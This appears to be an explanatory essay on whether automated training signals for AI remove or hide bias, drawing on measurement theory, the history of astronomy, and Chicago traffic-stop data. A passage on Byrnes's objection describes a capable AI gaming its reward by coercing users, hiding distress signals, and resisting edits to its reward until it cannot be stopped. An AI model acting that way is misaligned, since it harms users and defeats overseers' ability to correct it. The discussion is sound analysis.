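# Does automating data collection remove bias from AI training signals or hide it?

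## What a training signal measures and where human judgment enters it

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to data instead of following rules that someone wrote out in full. To do this, it needs a training signal, which is a record of which outputs count as right or as better than others. The signal can be a label on a photograph, a score for an essay or a number that a robot receives after each movement. People used to supply many of these signals by hand, and their prejudices and habits affected the labels. Developers now also take training signals from sensors, activity logs, automatic tests and other AI models. No person judges each item in these automatic records, but the records may still contain human judgment, depending on what they measure and who chose that measure.

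### Five training signals

To collect human labels, chatbot developers show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these comparisons a "proxy signal", because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

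In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the quantity that expresses the system's goal, coded so that higher is better. One of the paper's applications is a phone app that learns when to send health prompts. If the goal is to get people walking, the reward could be a sensor reading, such as the steps a wristband counts in the half hour after each prompt.

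A log entry can also serve as a training signal. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, logs whether a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company turns these entries into a reward. In its simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model gains by showing one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. No labeller is involved, but someone chose the 25% threshold that determines the rewards. A team that minded interruptions more could have chosen 50%, with rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and used the same log to train the model to show fewer suggestions.

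When a model writes code, a program can run that code against a set of tests and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this style of training, recommends such automatic tests wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time and can't be swayed by flattery. But a program only checks the rules it was given, and those rules can be wrong. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained AI agents on tasks such as banking and office work, with a program enforcing written rules. In 71 training runs, the agent completed its task but the program reported a violation. In 26 of those runs, the program had applied its rules correctly, and those rules blocked a legitimate action.

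Developers often use another AI model to score advice or essays, which no program can check. This AI rater usually works from a rubric, a list of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula, in which the reward is the sum, over all criteria, of the criterion's weight times the answer's score on it. The weights can matter as much as the scores. Suppose answer A gets 0.6 for accuracy and 1.0 for clarity, while answer B gets 0.9 and 0.2. With equal weights, A wins, 1.6 to 1.1. If accuracy counts three times as much as clarity, B wins, 2.9 to 2.8, even though the AI rater's scores are the same. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when answers can be verified, verification does not settle what to reward or by how much, because a developer may also care about length or style.

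### Constructs, proxies and validity

Each of these signals stands in for something the developer wants but cannot observe directly, such as helpfulness or good health. Psychologists faced the same problem by the 1950s, when they had many tests for qualities like anxiety but, for most of those qualities, no unquestionable standard to check a test against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to evaluate a test without such a standard. It calls the unobserved quality a *construct*, an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect to find reflected in test scores. The term now covers anything one wants to measure, in people or elsewhere, that may not be directly observable. A *proxy* is the recorded quantity that stands in for the construct, and *construct validity* is how far the evidence supports treating the proxy as a measurement of the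 construct.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. In that case, scores should also correlate with career aims, and a threat to the students' money should give a different result. Researchers can test each interpretation's predictions and rule out interpretations whose predictions fail. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," Cronbach and Meehl write. Similarly, even if Cursor's log perfectly records which suggestions programmers accepted, inferring that those suggestions were useful requires further evidence.

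The same paper contains what may be the best precedent for trusting an instrument over a person. People first judged temperature by touch. The expansion of mercury matched what they felt, different observers read it alike, and it made nature look more regular, since samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time. Kinetic theory later explained why, and by then the human sense of heat, the original standard, mattered little. So automation can improve on human judgment. But people came to trust the thermometer through a long series of checks against other evidence, and a new sensor or log has not gone through such checks merely because it is automatic.

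Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking into computing. They separate validity from *reliability*, which means that similar inputs give similar outputs at different times. A scoring model gave one New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, an implausible change for any teacher. Automatic systems can also be unreliable. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month that began when the person applied. A worker paid £1,000 a month who received wages on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers might have caught this by shifting the start date and comparing the results.

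For validity Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence. The right-hand column below puts each test to the code editor's log.

| Validity | The test | Applied to "accepted" as a measure of "useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Does a programmer who skims the accepted suggestions find them sensible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover all of the construct and nothing else? | Does acceptance reflect hidden bugs, or only convenience? |
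| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that have already proved valid? | Do expert reviewers also rate the accepted code highly? |
| Discriminant | Does it follow something it should not? | Does acceptance depend mostly on how short a suggestion is? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Is the accepted code still in the file a month later? |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Is acceptance higher for routine code, where help should be easiest to give? |
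| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Do programmers drift into accepting code they have not read? |

Validity comes in degrees. The convergent test, which checks whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, is the easiest for an invalid measure to pass. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree well with those of other programs that count arrests, but that agreement would not be evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, see a similar weakness in AI raters. Researchers mostly defend AI raters by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, but the people giving those ratings often had vague instructions and interpreted them differently. AI raters also tend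 to conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of the discriminant test.

### Noise, bias and real differences

Someone who measures a friend's height ten times gets ten slightly different numbers, because the ruler tilts or the eye misjudges a mark. These errors are called *noise*. They vary from reading to reading, and the average of many readings comes close to the true height. If the bottom two centimetres of the ruler have broken off, every reading comes out two centimetres too high, and taking more readings doesn't remove the error. This is *bias*, or systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more. A million profiles would therefore yield a very precise but wrong estimate of the height gap between the sexes.

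Bias can get into a record in four ways. *Observer bias* comes from the person who watches, judges or writes down each case. Labellers of offensive language are prone to mark harmless posts in African American English as offensive. *Instrument bias* comes from the device or program, and is often larger for some groups. A pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, misses dangerously low levels more often in Black patients than in white patients. *Selection bias* comes from which places, people or events get into the record. *Proxy bias* remains even when the proxy is recorded perfectly, because the proxy differs from the construct it stands for. Medical spending, for example, goes up with illness but also with access to a doctor.

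Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, divide faulty labels in nearly the same way. Their "human labeling bias" is observer bias, their "label measurement bias" is instrument bias, and their "construct gap" is proxy bias. Their scheme covers labels that already exist, so it leaves out selection. They also warn that the kinds overlap. Suppose a company uses promotions as a stand-in for skill. The payroll system may log every promotion correctly without human input, but a manager decided each one, and automating the last step of a record doesn't change the judgments people made before it.

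Their formal definition compares groups. A label is biased if the probability that it matches the construct differs between one group and the rest:

P(*Y*\* = *Ỹ* | *G* = *g*₀) ≠ P(*Y*\* = *Ỹ* | *G* ≠ *g*₀)

Here *Y*\* is the construct, *Ỹ* the recorded label and *G* the group. This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of bias, because it excludes errors that are the same for every group, such as the two centimetres the broken ruler adds to everybody. The data alone cannot reveal label bias, because *Y*\* is not in the data set and someone has to say what it is.

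This is also why a difference between groups is not in itself a sign of bias. In a widely used extract from the 1994 US census, about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. Li and colleagues do not count that gap as a fault in the data, because women did earn less and a model of income should reflect it. The same correct figures carry proxy bias when someone reads income as a measure of skill or of contribution to the economy. The absence of a gap can also be a warning. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes towards the church on which members and non-churchgoers scored differently. If the two groups had scored alike, there would have been good reason to doubt the scale.

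### Designing an automatic record

A hypothetical example shows where people's choices enter an automatic record. A town wants to know who drives dangerously. Until now, a police officer has stood by the road and decided whom to stop, which leaves room for observer bias. The council replaces the officer with speed cameras.

Someone has to choose what a traffic camera measures. Speeding, tailgating and texting at the wheel are all dangerous, but speed is easy to measure, so a town official chooses speed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, describe this step as narrowing a broad idea into an explicit definition. They complain that machine learning researchers often skip this step and go straight from the idea to the instrument. In the town, nobody writes down what "dangerous" means, so the camera's specification becomes the definition.

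Next an engineer builds the camera and chooses vehicles of known speed to calibrate it against. She chooses ordinary cars, so if the camera reads tall vans 2 km/h too fast, her tests will not show it.

A town with forty main roads can afford four traffic cameras. A planner could put them where crashes have happened, where residents complain most or where fines will bring in the most money. The cameras would record different drivers under each rule. Running them for another year would add data about those four roads but none about the other thirty-six.

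The speed limit is 50 km/h, but to allow for error, an official sets the camera to record an offence only at a reading of 56 or more. If a car and a van both travel at 54, the camera reads the van's speed as 56, so only the van's driver is fined. An error of 2 km/h, small enough to ignore in a table of speeds, can therefore determine whether the camera records an offence.

Suppose a town council uses cameras to photograph traffic. Some photographs are unusable, so a programmer writes a rule that discards any without a legible number plate. If the cameras face oncoming traffic and the town's motorcycles have plates only at the back, the rule discards every photograph of a motorcycle. The council could have a clerk check the doubtful photographs instead, but that would put a human observer back in the process.

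Finally, the town trains a model to predict dangerous drivers. A data analyst labels everyone with a recorded offence 1 and everyone else 0. The zeros include careful drivers, people who speed on the other thirty-six roads, and every motorcyclist in town.

The officer's discretion at the roadside is gone, which is a real gain. A handful of people made the remaining choices, mostly before the first car went by, and the finished table of plates, times, speeds and labels records none of them. Wallach and colleagues observe that when nobody has spelled out the definition, outsiders can find out about such choices only by examining the instrument, which few people besides its makers can do. Giving the design work to an AI system would not remove the choices either. According to *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), AI can easily draft candidate measures and work out what each would imply, but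 it cannot determine which of them answers the researcher's question. The question for any automatic record is therefore which of the four kinds of choice automation removes, which it leaves or adds, and which it makes harder to see.

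## The arguments for and against trusting automatic records

Some writers on measurement hold that an automatic record removes bias because nobody's habits or opinions affect the individual entries. Others hold that it hides bias because people choose the equipment and categories, and readers forget about those choices. A third group, scholars who study discrimination, argues that automation moves judgment from individual cases into a design, where outsiders can inspect it.

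### Removing the observer

Eighteenth-century astronomers timed stars by watching them drift across a thin wire in the telescope while listening to a clock tick off the seconds. The observer noted the star's position at the last tick before it crossed the wire and at the first tick after, and from these he estimated the moment of crossing to a tenth of a second. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook, whose times were about eight tenths of a second later than Maskelyne's own. Astronomers used such times to calculate longitude, and a point on the equator moves about 370 metres in eight tenths of a second.

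About two decades later, the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel compared his timings with those of other skilled observers. He found that he recorded the same stars more than a second earlier than one colleague did, so Kinnebrook had probably not been careless. *Astronomers Mark Time* (Schaffer, 1988) explains that astronomers called these differences between observers the *personal equation*. It is a very pure form of observer bias, and averaging more of Kinnebrook's timings would not have removed it.

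The electro-chronograph, an American invention that reached Europe in the mid-nineteenth century, took over part of the observer's job. Instead of counting ticks and estimating tenths of a second, he pressed a key when the star reached the wire, and an electric current marked the moment on a moving strip. His eye and finger still took time to react, and astronomers disagreed about how to deal with this. Canales (2001), in *Exit the frog, enter the human*, describes one camp that wanted to eliminate the observer with chronographs and photography, and another that wanted to train and discipline him. Adolph Hirsch, who ran the Swiss observatory at Neuchâtel, attributed the differences between observers mainly to their brains, while Charles Wolf in Paris attributed them to skill and education. Hirsch wanted observers to measure their personal corrections "not once and for all, but during short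 intervals of time". Canales points out that this rule suited him, because it placed most of the work on large observatories with many observers, and his own had opened with one astronomer and two instruments.

In the 1890s, observatories began to adopt a micrometer that recorded the times of a star's crossing while the observer only had to keep a moving wire on the star. The differences between observers' timings fell to a small fraction of what they had been. Astronomers could tell that automation had succeeded because they had built artificial stars, points of light whose true crossing times they knew, and had tested observers against them.

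Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, in *Objectivity* (2007), describe a wider change in nineteenth-century science toward *mechanical objectivity*, the effort to keep the scientist's will out of a picture by having a machine or a fixed procedure produce it. They open with Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who began in 1875 to light falling drops with a brief flash and draw their splashes. His published drawings showed symmetrical crowns. In 1894 he managed to photograph the splashes, and they were lopsided. He had seen irregular splashes before but had left them out as poor examples of an ideal form.

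Photographs made without human intervention avoided observer bias, but they also recorded dust, blur and faults in the apparatus, which introduced instrument bias. Daston and Galison show that twentieth-century scientists came to rely on experts to interpret and correct such images. For a 1960s atlas of the sun's magnetic field, scientists used their own judgment to smooth the instrument's output and remove marks the instrument had made.

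A modest version of the case for automation grants all this. The psychologist Catharine Fairbairn and the computer scientist Nigel Bosch want their colleagues to rely less on questionnaires and more on wearable sensors and on AI analysis of video, photographs and speech. Fairbairn and Bosch, in *Lesser of Two Evils*, say outright that such measures will never be objective. Their argument is about what kind of error each method makes. Suppose a study asks people about their drinking and about their marriage, and finds that the two kinds of trouble go together. Someone in a bad mood may describe both as worse than they are, and someone who cares about appearances may play both down. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the true levels, *M* is this shared error and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are noise, the two answers are

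*R*₁ = *T*₁ + *M* + *e*₁ and *R*₂ = *T*₂ + *M* + *e*₂.

Suppose people report both their drinking and their marital trouble, and mood and self-presentation shift both answers by the same error, *M*. If the errors are unrelated to the true levels, *T*₁ and *T*₂, the covariance of the answers (how far they rise and fall together) is Cov(*T*₁, *T*₂) + Var(*M*). If *M* accounts for 30% of the variation in each answer, the answers will have a correlation of 0.3 even when drinking and marital trouble are unrelated. A larger sample only makes this false correlation look more certain. If a sensor worn on the skin measures the alcohol instead, its errors are unrelated to how the wearer feels about the marriage, and the false correlation disappears.

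Fairbairn and Bosch conclude that the errors of automated measures are more likely to be random than systematic. The algebra supports only the narrower claim that a sensor's errors are unlikely to be the same as a questionnaire's. A sensor that reads low for everyone with dark skin makes a systematic error, which will distort any comparison between groups. They also warn that AI measures are often trained on human reports and can pick up the reports' faults.

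### Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the boldest current argument for taking people's judgments out of training signals in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton helped to found the field of reinforcement learning. The chapter is mainly about how capable AI can become, but its argument rests on a claim about observer bias.

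Chatbots usually learn from experts who rate a piece of advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this *human prejudgement* and argue that it limits performance, because a system can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Suppose treatment A relieves headaches in 70% of patients and treatment B in 50%, but doctors learned B at medical school and prefer it in four comparisons out of five. A health assistant trained on the doctors' preferences will recommend B, and a million more comparisons will only reinforce that preference. An assistant rewarded whenever a patient reports relief could try each treatment on a few hundred people and find that A works better.

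They make the same point with examples from history. A system that had learned from experts 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and observing the results. Without that contact with the world, they write, even a sophisticated system would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Sutton had held a similar position for years. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he co-wrote, gives low priority to special training sets and human assistance because such methods typically do not improve as computing power grows.

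As a replacement, Silver and Sutton propose the *grounded reward*, which is taken from measured consequences in the environment. A health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's from exam results, and a materials-design system's from the measured strength of a sample. People may still supply the measurement. If someone eats a cake and says it was tasty, that report is grounded because it describes what the recipe led to, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts a tasty cake is prejudging. A grounded reward can therefore contain plenty of human opinion, as long as people give that opinion after the result.

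Silver and Sutton's evidence comes largely from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, using feedback from a proof-checking program on each step. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. In both cases the training signal is the goal itself, because the rules determine who wins a game and a formal proof is correct when every step follows. Silver and Sutton themselves say that earlier systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones with many vague goals. Health and education are open-ended in this way, so success at Go is weak evidence about them.

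To show that rewards will be easy to find, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists more than twenty quantities the world already provides, including distance, energy consumption, profit, exam results, likes and success. These quantities depend on human judgment to very different degrees. Instruments can measure distance or energy with little dispute about what the numbers mean. But profit depends on accounting rules, exam results depend on what the examiners chose to ask, a like records someone's opinion, and success can't be measured until someone has defined it.

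A system that pursued any one of these numbers would be hard to steer, and Silver and Sutton deal with that problem through a scheme with two levels. The user states a goal in ordinary words. A neural network then takes in the system's dealings with the user and the environment and turns them into a single reward, choosing and combining signals to suit the goal. The user reports now and then how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts its choice of signals. In the simplest version, where the network only sets a weight *w* for each signal *s*, the scheme looks like this:

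- lower level: find the behaviour π(*w*) that maximises *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ
- upper level: adjust the weights *w* to maximise the user's feedback on π(*w*)

The lower level can run all day on automatic records, and the upper level needs a person only occasionally, so a little human data could guide a great deal of automatic learning. Investors take the general idea seriously. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about a billion dollars.

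### Who chose heart rate, sleep and steps?

In Silver and Sutton's example of the scheme, a user says "improve my fitness" and the reward might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The network selects these measures, not the user, and before any feedback arrives its selection depends entirely on what its developers built into it or what it learned from earlier data. It is also limited to what a wristband records, which seldom includes strength, balance or flexibility, though these are parts of fitness too.

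Small differences in the choice of measurements matter. A page earlier, the same essay describes a health assistant whose reward uses *resting* heart rate, sleep and *activity levels*. The two lists would train different assistants. Exercise raises the heart rate for an hour but lowers the resting heart rate over months, so a developer who confused the two could give the signal a weight with the wrong sign. Swimming counts as activity but produces no steps. Someone in a wheelchair could train hard every day and score zero on steps, and someone on beta blockers, which slow the heart, would look fit without training. These errors are proxy bias that falls on particular groups, and they can occur even when the sensors are perfectly accurate.

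Silver and Sutton would reply that the reward adapts. Suppose an assistant starts with equal weights and sends its user on long evening walks. She gets plenty of steps but sleeps badly, and her weekly satisfaction drops from 8 to 5. The network raises the weight on sleep, and the assistant moves the walks to lunchtime. Here the scheme works as its designers hope, and better than a panel of experts would, since none of them knows how she sleeps. The wheelchair user could also report low satisfaction, and the network could switch from steps to heart rate.

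Reweighting the signals using feedback works when the user notices the problem and connects it with the assistant. If the walks slowly wear out her knee, she may still feel better every week for two years and say so. No signal records the damage, and her feedback increases the weight on steps. Reweighting can't account for something that neither the signals nor the feedback measures. It also relies ultimately on a human judgment, and an unusually imprecise one, because satisfaction depends on flattery and mood as well as fitness.

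The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more fundamental objection in April 2025. He imagines a system that can choose among a hundred real-world inputs, such as body mass index, company profits or online likes, and give each a weight, and he asks what a very capable system would do to maximise any of the resulting rewards. If the reward combines heart rate and steps, the surest method might be to threaten the user into exercising. Adding a penalty for signs of distress gives the system a reason to suppress those signs. In Byrnes's view, every available mixture has some flaw of this kind, so a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

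He also doubts that feedback can keep repairing the reward, though he grants that it can today. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points while its boat was on fire, and programmers could fix that by changing the points. But a system that plans well enough will foresee that people may edit its reward, and will treat the edit as an obstacle to its current goal. It might behave well until nobody can stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

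Their essay does address gaming. They compare the reward to the goals people set for one another, which people revise when they see somebody exploiting the wording, and they suggest that signs of human concern could change a system's reward before the system did great harm. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting a system as it gets better at avoiding correction, and Byrnes's argument on that point concerns systems far more capable than a fitness app. An ordinary app with a poor mixture of signals will mostly give poor advice. His point about the menu already applies to ordinary apps, because the developer chooses which signals to offer, even if there are a hundred of them.

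In reply, the blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* (August 2026) accepts that AI systems should learn from experience, but asks which observations should become rewards and which signal should take priority when two conflict. Silver and Sutton leave both questions to the network and the user. That may be a good division of labour, but although grounded rewards remove an expert's judgment of each piece of advice, they still depend on a judgment about what good health consists of, which is now divided among a developer, a neural network and an occasional satisfaction score.

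### How people make data

Historians and sociologists of science have long argued that choices like these lie behind every record. The historian Geoffrey Bowker wrote in *Memory Practices in the Sciences* (2005) that "raw data is both an oxymoron and a bad idea" and that data should be cooked with care. Lisa Gitelman took the phrase for the title of a collection of essays, *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013), whose contributors trace how people in different fields decided what to record and in what units. In one of the essays, Daniel Rosenberg explains that "data" is Latin for "things given" and that early writers in English used it for whatever an argument took for granted. In that older sense, data are what people have agreed to start from, whether or not they are true.

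A step count shows what Bowker means by cooking. A wristband measures acceleration many times a second, and a program counts a step when the pattern of movement meets conditions that engineers chose. Someone who walks a kilometre with both hands on a pram barely swings an arm, so the program may count few steps. The data passed to a reward function includes the step count but not the engineers' conditions, so the count looks like a plain fact about the world.

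danah boyd and Kate Crawford, in *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), apply the argument to logs from phones and social media. They object to the belief that very large data sets are objective because nobody designed them as a survey. Analysts still clean the data, which means deciding which attributes count and which to ignore. Twitter accounts were a common source at the time, and boyd and Crawford point out that accounts are not people: one person may have several, several people may share one, and some are run by programs. More data does nothing about this. They also describe a proxy problem. Phone records can show who spends most time in contact with whom, and researchers may read frequent contact as closeness. But many people spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, and it does not follow that the colleagues matter more to them.

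In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of statistics Theodore Porter offers an explanation for why people might overlook the choices. He noticed that officials rely most on strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, and railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies were ready to challenge the Corps's figures. Over the following decades, its engineers developed ever more detailed rules for calculating benefits. French state engineers, who had more prestige and faced fewer such challenges, could use their discretion. British actuaries, called before a parliamentary committee in 1853, resisted fixed rules and defended the need for judgment.

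"Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter writes. If he is right, people can trust an automatic record for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They may be right that no official could have changed the figure to favour a friend, but wrong to conclude that nobody's preferences went into it. For example, a town that fines drivers by camera stops officers from letting their neighbours off, but because the fines are impersonal, people are less likely to ask why the cameras are where they are.

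The weakness of this line of argument is that it applies equally to records made by hand. If people's choices shape every record, they shape a police officer's notebook as well as a camera's log, and the argument alone doesn't show which is further from the truth. Bowker's advice to cook data with care implies that some records are better than others. Automation in particular hides bias only if people question an automatic record less than they would question the same figures from a named person, or if its errors take longer to find. Porter's history makes the first condition plausible but doesn't measure either one.

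### Moving judgment into the design

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues by contrast that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. It starts with the difficulty of proving that a person is biased. An employer who turns down a Black applicant can cite experience or manner, and may sincerely believe that this was the reason. Researchers therefore have to look for discrimination across many decisions. In an earlier experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The result showed that employers in the two cities discriminated, but not whether a particular employer had wronged a particular applicant.

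An investigator can test a scoring program for bias directly by submitting one application twice, changing only the name, and comparing the scores. She can repeat this test ten thousand times, whereas a human reviewer might remember the earlier applications or make excuses for the different scores.

Kleinberg and his co-authors distinguish two programs. The *screener* scores new applicants, and may be too complicated for anyone to follow. The *trainer* builds the screener from past records. People have to specify which past cases the trainer learns from, which facts about each person to use, and which outcome to predict. These choices are explicit, so a court can ask to see them, and an expert can change one and run the trainer again. Nobody can rerun a human recruiter's past decisions with a different definition of merit. For example, a shop's program might predict managers' ratings and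 recommend 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. If an expert retrains it to predict sales per hour and the figures become 48% and 40%, the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 8, so 12 of the points came from the choice of outcome.

This view accepts most of what Bowker and boyd and Crawford say about choices, but differs on where those choices end up. An officer at the roadside makes hundreds of small decisions a month and could not list the reasons for them, whereas a camera's threshold of 56 km/h is one number in a settings file. If a council learns that the camera misreads vans, it can change that number and improve every later record. The same concentration makes mistakes more harmful, because a faulty setting affects every driver who passes any camera of that model, while a prejudiced officer affects the drivers on one road.

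The four authors write that "these benefits do not happen automatically." Somebody has to keep the training data and the instructions to the trainer, and investigators need a legal right to see them, which they often lack. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man objected to a Wisconsin court's use of a COMPAS risk score in sentencing him, because the score's maker kept the method secret and he could not challenge the result. The state's supreme court allowed the use of COMPAS, with written warnings to judges. Access alone may not be enough, either. In the shop example, the expert found the fault because sales figures existed as an alternative to managers' ratings. If the only data were steps recorded by a wristband, she could read all the code and still have no other data for retraining.

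### Evidence that would separate the three views

Each view is strongest on a different kind of bias. The astronomers' devices dealt with observer bias, while the phone records boyd and Crawford discuss suffer from proxy bias. A useful test therefore has to specify which bias is being measured. The table shows what we would expect under each view.

| Evidence | If automation removes bias | If automation hides bias | If automation moves judgment into design |
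|---|---|---|---|
| A machine takes over from people in recording the same events | Gaps between groups that observers caused disappear | Gaps remain, or return in what the machine fails to record | Gaps change with settings that someone can identify |
| Researchers compare the machine with a better measurement | Errors are small and similar for every group | Errors are larger for some groups, and users have missed them for years | Errors trace back to a component or a calibration sample |
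| Outsiders get the data, the code and the definitions | They find little wrong | They find serious faults that users had not suspected | They find faults that they could not have found in a person |
| Developers repair a known fault | There is little to repair | The fault survives in other signals that carry the same choice | One change corrects all later records |

Comparing people with machines also requires a standard that applies to both. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose one for decisions such as hiring in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. They look for "unjustified" disparities, where a decision-maker favours members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. Such disparities count regardless of intent or whether anyone considered group membership.

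Their approach avoids a flaw in the usual test for discrimination, which holds constant every recorded fact about the applicants and checks whether race still makes a difference. Suppose a firm favours people who played polo, which has no bearing on the work, and nearly all the polo players who apply are white. If researchers hold polo constant, the racial gap disappears from their results even though it existed in the hiring, an error called *included-variable bias*. Researchers can avoid it by comparing applicants who are equally likely to do the job well, whatever sport they played. Jung and colleagues call this *risk-adjusted regression*, and it works the same way whether a manager or a program made the choice.

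To find proxy bias in an automatic record, researchers need some record of who does the job well. If that record is a manager's rating, an applicant whom managers underrate will look less qualified, and a firm that rejects her will look fair. Researchers therefore need at least one other measurement that does not depend on the same proxy.

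## The same events recorded by people and by machines

A police officer and a speed camera on the same road produce two records of the same traffic. If the officer's stops show a large racial gap and the camera's tickets show a small one, differences in driving probably don't explain most of the gap in stops. Researchers have used such comparisons to look for observer bias in traffic enforcement. They have also compared gunfire recorded by microphones with emergency calls to find out how much gunfire people report.

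### Police stops and camera tickets in Chicago

*Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets from 2019 with the racial make-up of the drivers on each road. Earlier studies had often used nearby residents as the benchmark, although many drivers are only passing through. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of camera tickets and about 70% of police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for just under half of camera tickets and fewer than 20% of police stops.

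If half the drivers on a road are Black and they receive 54% of the camera tickets, a Black driver is 54/46, or 1.17, times as likely as another driver to get one. For police stops, the ratio is 70/30, or 2.33.

These figures depend on three different estimates of race. Officers write down a race when they report a stop. A camera photographs a number plate, so the researchers predicted race from the census tract, an area of a few thousand people, to which the city mailed the ticket (University of Illinois Chicago, *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*). For drivers on the road, they estimated race from mobile phone data and the racial make-up of the small census areas where the drivers lived. The phone data consisted of about 46 million modelled trips. A company called Replica used phone signals to model a "synthetic" population on a typical day in 2020, before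 the pandemic (Dean, 2024, *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*).

Predicting race from an address can hide bias. Suppose half of a tract's residents are Black and half are white, and only the Black residents get tickets. If the prediction follows the make-up of the tract, it will attribute half of those tickets to white drivers. This pulls the camera figure towards the racial make-up of drivers on the road, which the researchers estimated in a similar way, but doesn't affect the police figure. The problem is limited because many Chicago tracts have one large racial majority, but it could account for some of the difference between 54% and 70%.

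The race recorded in a police report is also a human judgment. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* found that among drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once, officers had recorded the race of 9% inconsistently. Three quarters of those 9% were recorded as both Hispanic and white, so the inconsistency probably affects Chicago's figures for white people more than its figures for Black people.

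The study reports that speed cameras also ticketed Black drivers disproportionately, though the disparity was much smaller than in police stops. Co-author Nebiyou Tilahun said the reason for the remaining gap was unclear and might be something the researchers had not examined, such as drivers' ages. The study leaves possible bias in camera placement for future research. Another co-author summarised it for the public under a stronger headline, *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024).

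The two records also cover different offences. Cameras catch speeding, but Levinson reports that more than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned number plates, registration or equipment. As Levinson states in the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024), the comparison assumes that racial differences in camera violations are similar to those in other traffic violations. That assumption may be wrong, because people with less money may take longer to fix a broken tail light but drive no faster. Part of the gap in police stops would then reflect real differences in equipment.

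Even so, the gap between 1.17 and 2.33 is large, and officers' choices probably cause much of it. A model trained on police stops to predict who breaks traffic laws would learn those choices, while one trained on camera tickets would learn much less about them and more about who drives fast past a camera.

### Why Black households received twice as many camera tickets

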